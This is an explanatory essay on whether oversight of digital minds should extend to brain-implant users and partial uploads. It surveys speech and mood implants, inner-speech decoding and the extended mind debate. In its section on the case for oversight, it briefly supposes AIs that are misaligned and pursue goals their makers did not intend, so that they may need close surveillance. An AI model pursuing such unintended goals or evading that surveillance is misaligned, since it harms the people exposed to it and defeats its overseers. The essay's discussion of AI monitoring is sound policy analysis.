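# Brain-implant users, partial uploads and where oversight of digital minds should begin

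## What is oversight of digital minds, and who falls between the categories?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It may be an artificial intelligence or a brain emulation, which is a simulation of one particular human brain, detailed enough to think and react as that person would. The physical material a mind runs on is its substrate, which has been living neurons for every human so far and would be silicon chips or something similar for a digital mind. Some writers expect that a society with many digital minds will have to inspect the computers that run them, and sometimes the thoughts inside. This is called cognitive oversight, in which an authority inspects the processes that make up a mind's thinking, as distinct from its outward acts.

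Most people would object if a government inspected human thought in the same way. So a rule of this kind needs a test of whose thinking it covers. The obvious test is substrate, which would allow inspection of computers but not of brains. But a few people already have computers wired into their brains, and more elaborate mixtures are conceivable. A partial upload is a person some of whose brain functions have moved to artificial hardware while the rest remain biological. Under a substrate test, the rule would cover only part of that person's thinking.

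Writers disagree about whether a digital mind has to be conscious. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, reserve the term for computer systems capable of subjective experience. The 67 experts they surveyed gave a median estimate of 90% that such systems are possible in principle, though some of them study digital minds professionally, which may raise the figure. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, allowed that digital minds might already exist to a very limited extent. Brain emulations certainly do not exist. Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People FAQ*, says the obstacle is neuroscience, because researchers can observe too little of what a brain does to write software that does the same. Karnofsky guesses that today's computers could already run such software.

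Two properties of digital minds matter a lot for oversight. Anyone with spare hardware can copy software exactly, so an owner who deletes a mind can replace it at once. Digital minds could also be fast. Because chips are much faster than neurons, Shulman and Bostrom consider it likely that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. Even at a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience more than five years during a weekend out of an inspector's sight.

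### The case for looking inside computers

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue that society must be able to govern whatever runs on hardware capable of hosting a digital mind, and that this would require monitoring privately owned computers.

Their first reason is that abuse could be hidden. An owner could create a mind, imprison it, torment it, copy it against its will and delete it, all inside one machine, without anyone outside seeing. They suggest something like the services that protect children from abuse at home. Karnofsky writes that if server owners were allowed to run anything on their servers, people might make digital copies of themselves, experiment on the copies, force them to work, or release them for any other server owner to abuse.

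Theft is another reason for oversight. If a stolen program is a person, the thief is holding someone captive, and Bostrom and Shulman compare such piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking. They also worry about AIs that are dangerous to everyone else, either because criminals direct them or because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. Such AIs may need close surveillance, at least during some phases of the transition to advanced AI. If most citizens and most economic activity were inside computers, minimum wage laws, safety rules and drug prohibitions would have to apply there too, or they would cover hardly anyone.

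A register of which minds run where, plus some check on how their owners treat them, would do much to prevent piracy and captivity without anyone having to read a mind's thoughts. But Bostrom and Shulman also worry about mind crime, in which an AI creates conscious beings within its own mind and abuses them there. In one of their examples, a contented digital mind plays a character in agony. This would normally harm nobody, just as when a human actor does it. But if the mind did its "method acting" by building an internal model of the character so detailed that the model itself suffered, the actor would feel fine and the audience would notice nothing. The same might happen without any cruelty if an AI tried to predict a person's reaction by running a model of that person detailed enough to have experiences. Only someone who could examine the AI's thinking would find the victim, so Bostrom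 and Shulman conclude that protecting digital minds may require monitoring and restricting harms that occur wholly within an AI's private thought.

Other writers use "mind crime" more loosely. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics What Duties Do We Owe a Sentient Digital Mind* reports a definition that covers any abuse, exploitation or suffering of digital minds, wherever it happens. Only the narrower sense matters for cognitive oversight, because it alone refers to crimes that take place within thought.

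The case for oversight depends heavily on digital minds being able to suffer, except for the part about dangerous AIs, which would hold even if no computer ever felt anything. It is also hard to know what an inspector should look for. *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* argues that the list is too anthropomorphic. Humans suffer from coercion and captivity because evolution gave them drives that coercion frustrates, whereas a mind with different drives might suffer from something that no child-protection officer would recognise. The paper gives the hypothetical example of propaganda bots for which being kept off social media feels like suffocation. This is a good objection to applying human categories to alien minds, but it has much less force for a brain emulation or a partial upload, whose drives would be human.

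Who holds the power to inspect also matters. Bostrom and Shulman warn that the same technological era could bring despots who are immune to overthrow and governments that coerce their subjects into loyalty. They think monitoring could respect privacy, for instance through a digital inspector that discards its memories after reporting whether it found a crime, but they concede that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

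They offer this "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to endorse it officially. They also say that calling for government regulation would be premature given how little anyone knows. The text began as a 2020 draft. Someone replying to the critic as one of its authors described it as a working outline left over from an abandoned book.

No regime of this kind exists anywhere. Today, outsiders inspect AI systems held by companies. In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

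### Four things that "oversight" can mean

People may take "overseeing" a brain implant to mean checking that the device is safe or reading its user's mind. The word covers at least four activities, which intrude on a person to very different degrees.

Certifying a device is the mildest form of oversight. A regulator checks that an implant is safe and works as its maker claims. Outside the trials that supply the evidence, it need not look at what any particular user is thinking. Regulators already do this. In November 2026, the implant company Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results could support a request to sell the device. The implant itself remains investigational and has not been approved, as Hollie Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

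An authority can instead read the data a device or server has stored and learn what someone felt, asked or planned earlier, much as police do when they search a phone. How much it learns depends on what the designers chose to record, and if a device keeps no log, there is nothing to inspect later.

An authority could also read thoughts as they happen, though present-day implants allow this only in a limited way. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes work by Valerie Voon's team with 26 patients whose depression had resisted treatment. The electrodes that stimulated the patients' brains could also record from them. The strength of one slow rhythm in a small, deep region correlated with symptoms of depression and with passing states of anxiety. An observer with that signal might be able to tell that a patient had become anxious, but not what the patient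 was anxious about. With a full emulation, every state of the simulated brain would be in a computer's memory, available to anyone with access, and the main difficulty would be working out what it meant.

Finally, an authority could alter thought by changing what a person feels, wants or remembers. Bostrom and Shulman expect that technology will eventually allow fairly precise control over human motivation, and that others could reprogram a digital mind's goals directly. Their suggested safeguards include stricter standards of informed consent, limits on certain kinds of modification, and letting an earlier saved copy of a digital mind review and veto later changes. This last safeguard requires a saved copy, which a human with an ordinary brain doesn't have, and a partial upload could save only the artificial part.

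### Five people between the categories

Five test cases cover most of the ground between an ordinary human and a digital mind. Two of them already exist.

- The motor-implant user is paralysed and moves a cursor through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records or stimulates brain activity and exchanges signals with a computer. Such people exist, and Neuralink alone counts more than 30 participants so far, according to Silverman.
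- The mood-implant patient has a stimulator that detects a personal electrical signature of worsening depression and delivers current in response. A few such patients exist, all in research: *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reported four people enrolled in one study.
- The cloud-memory user depends for recall and planning on a cloud prosthesis, which is software on remote servers that performs part of a person's remembering, planning or speaking. This person is hypothetical, at least in the strong form in which the remote model does the work that memory and foresight do for everyone else.
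- The half-replaced person has artificial neurons in place of half the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that does much of the work of perception, language and planning. This person is hypothetical too, and amounts to stopping midway through a thought experiment in which Karnofsky swaps the neurons of a brain, one at a time, for digital devices that send the same signals.
- The neuron-graft user carries a graft of living, lab-grown neurons, and hardware reads from those neurons and writes to them. Researchers have so far done this only in mice.

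The phone user and the full brain emulation are fixed points for comparison at either end of the range. The phone user keeps appointments, photographs and half-finished messages on a device, but hardly anyone would say that a search of the phone is a search of the user's brain. The full brain emulation has no biological part left, so it is by definition a digital mind and falls within what Bostrom and Shulman would have society monitor. It is also as human in its memories and attachments as the person it came from, and on their view a difference in substrate alone does not affect moral status.

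The half-replaced person is the clearest partial upload of the five. The motor-implant user is not one, because the implant only carries commands out of the brain, which still forms them. The cloud-memory user is harder to classify. If objects outside the brain can be literal parts of a person's mind, as the extended mind thesis claims, then some of this person's mind is running in a data centre. If the remote software is only a tool, like a very good notebook, then this person has an ordinary brain and uses an outside service.

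The mood-implant patient shows how quickly the four kinds of oversight overlap in practice. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes the stages of a trial, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in people with major depression. Doctors first place temporary electrodes across several brain regions and spend some days looking for a spot where stimulation helps and a signal that marks the patient's bad periods. Patients with a suitable spot then receive a permanent implant, and the doctors tune both the detection and the stimulation. In the last stage, the researchers compare stimulation triggered by the patient's own signal with other conditions, including stimulation on a fixed schedule, without telling the patients which they are getting. When the signal controls the device, the device reads brain activity in order to alter it. Whoever sets the level that triggers stimulation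 is in effect deciding how low the patient may feel before the device intervenes. At present the doctors make that decision with the patient's consent. An authority that gained the same access for inspection would be able to change the patient's mood as well as observe it, unless the designers had separated the two functions.

Bostrom and Shulman do not say what their proposal would mean for any of these people. They mention in passing that biotechnology and other means may one day let others inspect human motivations too, but their monitoring rule concerns hardware *capable* of housing a digital mind, which gives odd results. A small implant that decodes cursor movements or detects a bad mood could presumably never house a mind, so the rule would not cover the two patients who actually have electronics in their heads. It would cover the cloud-memory user, whose skull is untouched, because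 a server that runs a large AI model is the sort of machine the rule is meant for. Hardware that does the work of half a neocortex would very likely count as well. The neuron-graft user's new cells are not computer hardware, so the rule would not cover them, even if the electronics attached to them gave an inspector a better view of the person's thinking than any of the other devices.

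## How much thinking do implants and remote software do today?

The devices that people with motor or mood implants carry today have very little computing power. What an inspector could learn from a device depends on what it does. It may transmit a thought, as when software turns an intended hand movement into cursor movement. It may complete a thought by supplying words or movements that the user left out. A few devices help form thoughts by changing what a person feels or remembers before there is a thought to transmit.

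### From electrode to sentence

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of a speech implant in daily use. Its participant, known as T15, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He is paralysed, and strangers cannot understand his speech. He communicated at six or seven words a minute with a head-operated mouse or an expert interpreter. Over nearly two years, he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job.

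Surgeons placed four small grids, with 256 electrodes in all, in the part of T15's cortex that controls the muscles of speech. Neurons there still fire when he tries to talk. The grids do no computing. Wires carry the signals through his skull to four networked computers on a cart in his bedroom or living room. The first computer controls the recording, which takes 30,000 readings a second from each electrode. An inspector who tapped the wires would get voltages that mean nothing without the software that processes them, though they contain everything that software could extract, and possibly more.

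The second computer looks for spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal. It counts how often each voltage crosses a threshold and measures the signal's power, which gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. Neuralink's implant does this step inside the skull. *Pager Plays MindPong*, the company's 2021 account of the implant in a monkey, describes a chip that detects spikes on 1,024 electrodes and sends the counts by Bluetooth to a nearby computer every 25 milliseconds. Someone who intercepted that link would get the counts but not the voltages, which is somewhat less than they would get by tapping T15's wires.

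The third computer is the first from which an inspector could tell roughly what T15 was trying to say, including a sentence he abandoned halfway. On it, a neural network trained on his earlier sentences estimates, every 80 milliseconds, how likely it is that he is attempting each of the 39 sounds of American English.

The fourth computer turns sounds into words. A language model uses statistics about which words tend to follow others to generate likely sequences from a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words. When T15 finishes, a large language model rescores the candidates, and the final text appears after a median of about 1.8 seconds. At this stage an inspector could see both the final sentence and the rejected candidates.

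T15 can then correct the text, rate its accuracy, have a synthetic version of his old voice read it aloud, or type it into his own computer. None of the decoding happens on a remote server, and his words reach one only when he sends an email or searches the web, as anyone else's would.

The system also saves the data from every session to train later decoders, unless T15 switches on a privacy mode, which puts a red border around the screen and stops all saving. An inspector would be far more interested in this archive than in the hardware in T15's skull, because it holds many months of his conversations with family and colleagues, together with the brain activity that produced them. The researchers have not released the archive, to protect his privacy.

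Cursor control uses the same electrodes but fewer processing steps, with no language model. Every 10 milliseconds a decoder outputs a speed and direction for the pointer, and T15 can adjust how readily the software registers a click. At first he imagined moving a mouse with his hand, but he says that he later stopped thinking about movement and relied on "intuition". An inspector could learn little from the decoder's output beyond where the pointer was going. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025), a paralysed man used the same kind of signal to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E remotely around an obstacle course. He steered and set the speed by attempting to move his right thumb, and stopped the car by attempting to move his left index finger. Mistakes are more dangerous with a car than with a pointer, but this device also only transmits what its user intends.

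### The state of the devices in late 2026

These systems are getting smaller. Signals that once went to a wall of computers may now go to a single laptop or tablet, the researcher Leigh Hochberg said in Michigan Public's *Click, speak, move* (2025). T15's cart is bulky partly because it is research equipment, and Card and colleagues expect later versions could fit into a portable unit.

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). By November it had more than 30. That month, US regulators approved a pivotal trial called LINK, which may include people with ALS. Silverman notes that Neuralink did not announce how many people the trial will enrol or how long it will last. One existing participant, a medical student, uses the implant to study for up to 17 hours a day.

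Paradromics, a rival, implanted its Connexus device in its first long-term participant in June 2026. By September the participant, a woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease, was choosing her own words and using the system to talk with her grandchildren by phone. Connexus sends its signals wirelessly through intact skin to an external computer. Another competitor, Synchron, announced Chiral in March 2025, an AI model built to interpret brain signals across many tasks. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) list it among the first of its kind.

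Speeds vary with the method. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a study in which two participants typed by attempting finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. The faster reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Neuralink's participants have reached 40 words a minute by a similar method, and the company is aiming for 140 in a separate speech trial called VOICE. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports speeds of 62 and 78 words a minute for two earlier speech implants, compared with about 160 in natural conversation. T15 averaged a slower 56 words a minute, but did so in ordinary life at home.

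Some descriptions of these devices greatly overstate what they do. In *The Merge*, Vance profiles Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, and writes of artificial intelligence being "fused right into his brain". If Arbaugh's implant works like the one in the monkey, the part in his head counts spikes, and software on a nearby computer interprets them to work out where he wants the cursor to go, while Arbaugh plans the chess move himself.

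### Can an implant pick up silent thought?

All the systems described so far rely on the user trying to move or speak. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether electrodes placed to record attempted speech also pick up people silently talking to themselves. The four participants included T15.

The first test used seven short words, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For one woman with ALS, software identified the word she was imagining in 72.6% of trials, compared with 97.9% when she tried to say it aloud. Imagined and attempted speech produced similar patterns in the same small brain regions, but the patterns were weaker for imagined speech. Three participants then imagined whole sentences while software decoded them in real time. It got between 14% and 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary,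 and between 26% and 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of the participants tried.

Those participants were cooperating, so the researchers also tested whether they could decode thoughts nobody had asked for. They had the woman with ALS memorise a row of three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. They could partly recover the sequence from her speech area, but not when the same movements were shown as a drawing, which is easier to remember as a picture. She was probably silently repeating something like "up, right, up" to remember the arrows. In another test, T15 and a second participant counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the software decoded rose as the count went on.

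The decoder failed on more open-ended thinking. When participants thought about a favourite film quotation, for example, the output was mostly gibberish, and the researchers chose not to publish it because it might still have revealed something private. So present implants can pick up fragments of silent thought, mainly when the thought is in words and the task limits the likely words.

Kunz and colleagues also tested two ways to stop a speech implant from voicing thoughts its user didn't mean to share. One trains the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This worked on recorded data, but the team had not yet tried it live. The other keeps the system locked until the user silently says a chosen keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly detected whether the user had said the keyword 98.75% of the time.

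The password protects well against accidents but poorly against an inspector, because it controls only what the system outputs. The electrodes keep recording inner speech even when the system is locked, and the software must continuously process that speech to detect the keyword. Anyone with the raw recordings could run a different decoder on them. Kunz and colleagues found that even a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech at better than chance. T15's privacy mode protects better against a later search because it leaves nothing to search.

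Companies are now trying to decode inner speech, since imagining words is less tiring than trying to say them. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that in 2026 a participant in Neuralink's VOICE trial produced audible words from imagined speech. Paradromics says it has found distinct neural patterns for listening, preparing to speak, attempting to speak and imagining speech. Such a device still only transmits, but it has access to thoughts the user may not have decided to express, and it can output them without the user moving a muscle.

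### When software finishes what the user started

Brain signals are noisy, so designers often let software supply part of the action. In T15's system, the software supplies very little. He selects on-screen buttons by looking at them, and the software pulls his gaze marker towards the centre of the nearest button.

AI copilots go further by helping to steer towards the user's likely goal. Johannes Lee and colleagues tested this in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), using brain activity recorded through the scalp. With the copilot, a paralysed participant's hit rate on cursor targets was 3.9 times higher. He could also use a robotic arm to move blocks to chosen places, which he could not do without the copilot.

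A newer system divides the work more sharply. The user decides what should happen, and the software works out much of how to do it. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), 18 healthy people picked an object by looking at it and triggered an action by imagining a movement. Labels such as "Place" and "Use" appeared in their view to guide them, and they shared control of the arm with the software. They managed to take a drink, use a drawer and operate an oven. But errors can be harder to spot than a plain decoder's shaky cursor, because when the arm smoothly picks up the wrong cup, the choice looks deliberate.

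Language models create the same problem with words. T15 rated each sentence the software produced. He marked 53.3% as correct and corrected another 12.9%. He rated a further 26.1%, or nearly 48,000 sentences, as mostly correct, which by his own account meant that at least about two thirds of the words were right. One of these read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Part of that sentence is not what T15 was trying to say, but a reader can't tell which part. The language model can only output real words and favours likely sequences, so when the software misreads a sound, the result tends to be a plausible statement about something else.

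This matters a lot if anyone reads the archive for evidence. An inspector looking for a threat or a confession might find one that the language model had assembled from a harmless remark the system decoded wrongly. T15's ratings would help, because when he marks a sentence as correct he adopts it, much as he would by signing a letter that a secretary typed. Test accuracy would help much less, because the system gets more than 99% of words right when T15 reads prompted sentences aloud, but nobody can check his private conversations against a script.

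The more of the output the brain signal determines, the less doubt there is about who wrote it. T15's decoder supplies evidence about sounds some twelve times a second, so the language model has relatively little to fill in. In *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026) consider systems in which the model would fill in far more. The implant might detect only that the user wants to refuse something, and a model trained on the user's old messages would write the full reply in the user's style. Or it might detect frustration, which the model could interpret as a request for help, a wish to do something else or physical discomfort. They call the result "agency erosion in translation", in which each stage loses some of what the person meant and adds something more fluent.

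Their paper reports no experiment, but the worry seems right for such designs. A yes-or-no signal cannot determine the wording of a paragraph, so nearly all of the wording would come from the model. If the user then read and approved the paragraph, the decision to send it would be the user's own, though the reasons given in it might not be. A user too tired or otherwise unable to correct it would have even less claim to be its author.

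### Devices that act on mood and memory

The mood-implant patient's device detects a pattern of brain activity and responds with brief bursts of current. It doesn't transmit or complete anything. Katherine Scangos and colleagues reported the first case in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (2021). Fast electrical activity in their patient's amygdala, a region involved in emotion, tracked her worst periods, and stimulating a different region relieved them. After they implanted a device that responded to this activity, she improved quickly and stayed better. This was only one patient, and later studies of the approach have also been very small, such as the one with four participants mentioned earlier.

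This device helps form thoughts, at least indirectly, because someone who is less depressed will think different things about the same day. Yet it contains almost nothing that an inspector would recognise as a thought. Detection and stimulation both happen inside the implant, and a log of them would show when the signal crossed a threshold and when the current flowed. T15's equipment, by contrast, contains whole conversations in plain English but has little influence on what he thinks. A rule that directed oversight at whatever is easiest to read would therefore apply mostly to devices that only carry messages.

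Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise another worry about such closed loops. Software that both reads and influences a brain could nudge its user towards choices that benefit someone else, too quickly for the user to notice. They also note that current models cannot read arbitrary thoughts without a good deal of cooperation and training from the user. However, closed loops no longer require surgery. Some consumer headbands monitor brain waves during sleep and play sounds meant to alter them.

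Memory prostheses come closest to doing part of the brain's work. Robert Hampson and colleagues, in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a structure needed for forming new memories. Their software learned how activity in one group of a patient's hippocampal cells predicted activity in the next group. While the patient was trying to remember an image, the researchers stimulated the second group with the pattern the software predicted. Performance on memory tests improved by a little over a third.

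In 2024 Brent Roeder and colleagues tried fixed stimulation patterns meant to help patients remember particular kinds of image, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed noticeably in about a fifth of the combinations of patient and category, sometimes for the worse. In both experiments, the device affected how well the patient's own cells stored memories but did not store any itself.

### How far this is from the hypothetical cases

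The cloud-memory user depends on remote software to remember and plan. T15's language model chooses between candidate sentences on a computer in his own home, and the nearest thing he has to an external memory is a screen of recent sentences that he can reuse. No implant described here relies on a data centre for recall or planning. But implant users could come to depend on remote software in this way without any advance in electrodes. T15 can already type whatever he likes into his own computer, so he could consult an AI model as easily as anyone else, and Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, expects implant users to control such models more effectively before long. Someone without an implant could also reach the cloud-memory user's position by relying heavily enough on a remote assistant through a keyboard.

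A person with half their cortex replaced is much further off. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so replacing half would take about 8 billion artificial ones. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or one for about every eight million neurons in that half, and they record from living cells without replacing any. The hippocampal experiments did compute the signals that one small group of cells should send, but the patients' own cells were still there and working.

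## When does a device count as part of a person's mind?

The extended mind thesis holds that objects outside the brain can literally be part of a person's mind. If this is true, an inspector who opens the right file on the cloud-memory user's server may be looking at one of the user's beliefs rather than a record the user relies on.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers began *The Extended Mind* (1998) with the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit the gaps below. They imagined three people judging whether a shape will fit. One rotates the shape in her head, another presses a button to rotate it on the screen, and a third, in a "cyberpunk future", has a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the button does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work clearly counts as thinking, just as the mental rotation does. But the button does the same job as the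 implant, and the only obvious difference is whether the work happens inside or outside the skull. That difference can't settle whether the button's work also counts as thinking, because whether it matters is the point in dispute.

Real players do something similar. Rotating a shape 90 degrees with the button takes about 0.3 seconds, compared with about a second mentally, and players often press it just to see whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers conclude that some of the player's thinking happens on the screen. Their rule, which philosophers now call the parity principle, is that a process counts as mental outside the head if it would count as mental inside it.

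### Inga, Otto and the notebook

Clark and Chalmers then argued that beliefs can extend beyond the brain too. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga presumably believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because people aren't thinking about most of their beliefs at any given moment. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

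Clark and Chalmers count the entry in Otto's notebook as one of his beliefs because it explains what he does in the same way that Inga's memory explains what she does. Saying that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook would add a step to the explanation of almost everything he does, and it would be as odd as saying that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that the two men's beliefs differ even though their brains do not. An opponent can reply that the twins share the belief that the address is in the notebook and then read different addresses.

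Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is constantly available, and Otto rarely acts on a matter it covers without checking it.
- He can access the information easily.
- He trusts what he finds automatically.
- He consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is there.

They are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, because a person could perhaps acquire an ordinary belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever endorsing it. They treat the other three as crucial.

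They also answer several objections based on differences between Otto and Inga. A thief could take the notebook, but a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't consult it in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while asleep. Otto has to look at a page, but the robot in the *Terminator* films sees its memories displayed in front of it, and they are still its memories. Each reply works quite well on its own, but they work less well against someone who thinks that many small differences add up to a large one.

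Clark and Chalmers claim that some beliefs and some processing extend beyond the head, but they do not claim that conscious experience does. They also expected the internet to fail several of their conditions, unless someone was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. This describes the cloud-memory user fairly well.

### Part of the thinking, or only a cause of it?

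A device *realises* a mental state if the state partly consists of what is going on in the device. It merely causes or supports the state if the state consists entirely of what is going on elsewhere. Coffee, for example, causes alertness but is not part of it. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, use this distinction to separate the extended mind thesis from milder views about how much people depend on their surroundings. They call the thesis increasingly popular but not dominant, and examine its consequences without arguing that it is true.

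The main rival to the extended-mind view holds that the mind is embedded in its surroundings but doesn't extend into them. The philosopher Michael Wheeler illustrates it with a jigsaw puzzle. Someone who turns the pieces around to look for a fit leaves less work for the brain to do. On the embedded view, all the thinking still happens inside the person, and the pieces are aids to it.

Robert Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) defends this alternative. Rupert accepts that nobody can fully understand human thinking without studying the tools people use, but says this doesn't make the tools part of that thinking. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, a historian needs to know about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Rupert thinks scientists should prefer the embedded view if it explains everything the extended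 view does, because it requires a much smaller change to how they think about minds.

Clark and Chalmers would reply that Rupert's explanations are more complicated, since he has to mention the notebook every time he explains something Otto does. But anyone who finds it incredible that a belief could be on paper will accept a slightly longer explanation, so simplicity alone probably won't decide the matter.

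Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object more directly. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and give what they take to be Clark's answer, that it was coupled to the mathematician. They call this reasoning the coupling-constitution fallacy, the mistake of concluding that an object is part of a mind just because it is closely connected to one. For example, the nerves that drive a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it.

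Adams and Aizawa judge an object by the kind of process going on inside it. They think a cognitive process must involve states that have meaning in their own right. The ink in Otto's notebook has meaning only because people have agreed on how to use words, while patterns of firing neurons have meaning without any such agreement. They also argue that brains and tools process information according to different principles, and that memory, for example, follows psychological laws that notebooks do not.

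In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark replied, according to Adams and Aizawa, that not every part of a mental process needs meaning of its own. People can think by picturing overlapping circles, for instance, and convention determines what the overlap stands for. They also report his suggestion that notebooks and biological memory might follow common principles of storing and retrieving information. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention settles what circles on paper mean, but that how a mental image gets its meaning is a separate matter. They add that common principles are so far only a possibility.

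Their objection seems right about pencils and notebooks, but it is weaker against current AI. They argued that brains and electronics work differently, citing the fact that brains can process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while DVD players, mobile phones and personal computers could not. Software can now do all three. It may still work differently from a brain, but the gap in ability is no longer evidence that it does. Their point about meaning is also harder to apply, because engineers do not assign a meaning to each number inside a trained neural network, any more than people assign meanings to their neurons. This leaves open whether those numbers mean anything in their own right.

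In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), Adams and Aizawa accepted that thinking outside the skull may be possible and denied only that anyone had shown a real case. So they could reject Otto's notebook as part of his mind and still accept a future cloud prosthesis, if the right kind of process occurred in it.

Defenders of the thesis have responded in two ways. Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, argues that all the main objections come down to the lack of an agreed criterion for what makes a process cognitive, and proposes one. Others have moved away from the parity principle. According to Wheeler, they hold that an outside resource need not work like anything in the brain, and may be valuable because it works differently and complements what the brain does. They therefore don't have to claim that a notebook resembles a hippocampus. But they give up the simple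 test of imagining the process inside the head, so they need another way to tell a part of the mind from a tool.

### How to stop everything from becoming mind

If a notebook can be part of a mind, it is not obvious why a library or a helpful neighbour can't be. Philosophers call this worry cognitive bloat. Rupert's example is telephone directory assistance. Otto can always ring the operator, he gets an answer easily, and he believes what he hears. If constant availability, easy access and automatic trust were enough, Otto would already believe the correct phone number of everyone listed, including people he has never heard of, a result Rupert calls absurd.

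Requiring past endorsement solves the problem, since Otto never accepted the strangers' phone numbers. But Rupert argues that it creates another problem, because conscious endorsement happens inside the person. If it decides which outside objects count, the boundary between person and world matters after all. It would also be arbitrary to require past endorsement for beliefs in a notebook when people pick up ordinary beliefs without it. This is a serious difficulty for the 1998 conditions, because defenders have to accept either that a person's mind can include many strangers' phone numbers or that the inside of the head has a special role.

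Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, offers a stricter test based on feedback. A person and a device form a single cognitive system only if each continuously affects the other during the task. The reasoning comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change together over time. If a device sends a person a fixed signal, an observer can describe what each contributes and add the two together. This no longer works when each constantly adjusts to the other, and Palermos argues that it then makes more sense to treat the pair as one system. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* similarly argues that causes which continuously act on each other can, in the right circumstances, be parts of a single thinking process.

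The feedback test excludes directory assistance, and Palermos accepts that it also excludes shopping lists. It is less clear whether it excludes Otto's notebook. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, describes how Palermos handles the case in a recent book. Beliefs change and adjust to one another, which notes on a page don't do, so the notes may not be beliefs. But Otto's memory is also a process of storing, encoding and retrieving information, and Palermos says this process extends into the notebook even if the notebook contains no beliefs.

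This seems more plausible than saying that Otto's belief is in his pocket, but it makes the result depend on how long the task lasts. If the task is finding one address, Otto reads a page and the page doesn't change, as with a shopping list. If the task is remembering things over several years, Otto and the notebook keep changing each other, though hardly continuously.

The feedback test also has some strange results. A driver and a steering wheel affect each other continuously, but few people would say the wheel is part of the driver's mind. Feedback may show that two things form one system, but not that the system is a mind, so anyone who uses the test still needs to say which tasks count as thinking.

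### Applying the thesis to generative AI

Clark thinks AI can be part of a person's mind. In an interview that Stephen Downes quoted in 2025, Clark said that if information stored elsewhere is properly integrated with what the brain knows, "it counts as part of your extended mind". Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with more personalised AI. Personalisation probably matters because a chatbot that gives everyone the same answers is rather like directory assistance, while a system that has worked with one person for years and holds their notes is more like Otto's notebook.

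Unlike a notebook, generative AI produces things that its user never put there. Rupert imagined someone who fills an enormous database with a single keystroke. That person caused every entry to exist, but it would be silly to say that they believe them all. Similarly, someone who asks a language model for a travel plan has caused the plan to exist, but they haven't endorsed any of it until they have read and accepted it. If they accept and save it, it becomes much more like the entries in Otto's notebook. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) suggests that such cases need their own concept, somewhere between intention and extension, and uses drawing and writing with AI as examples.

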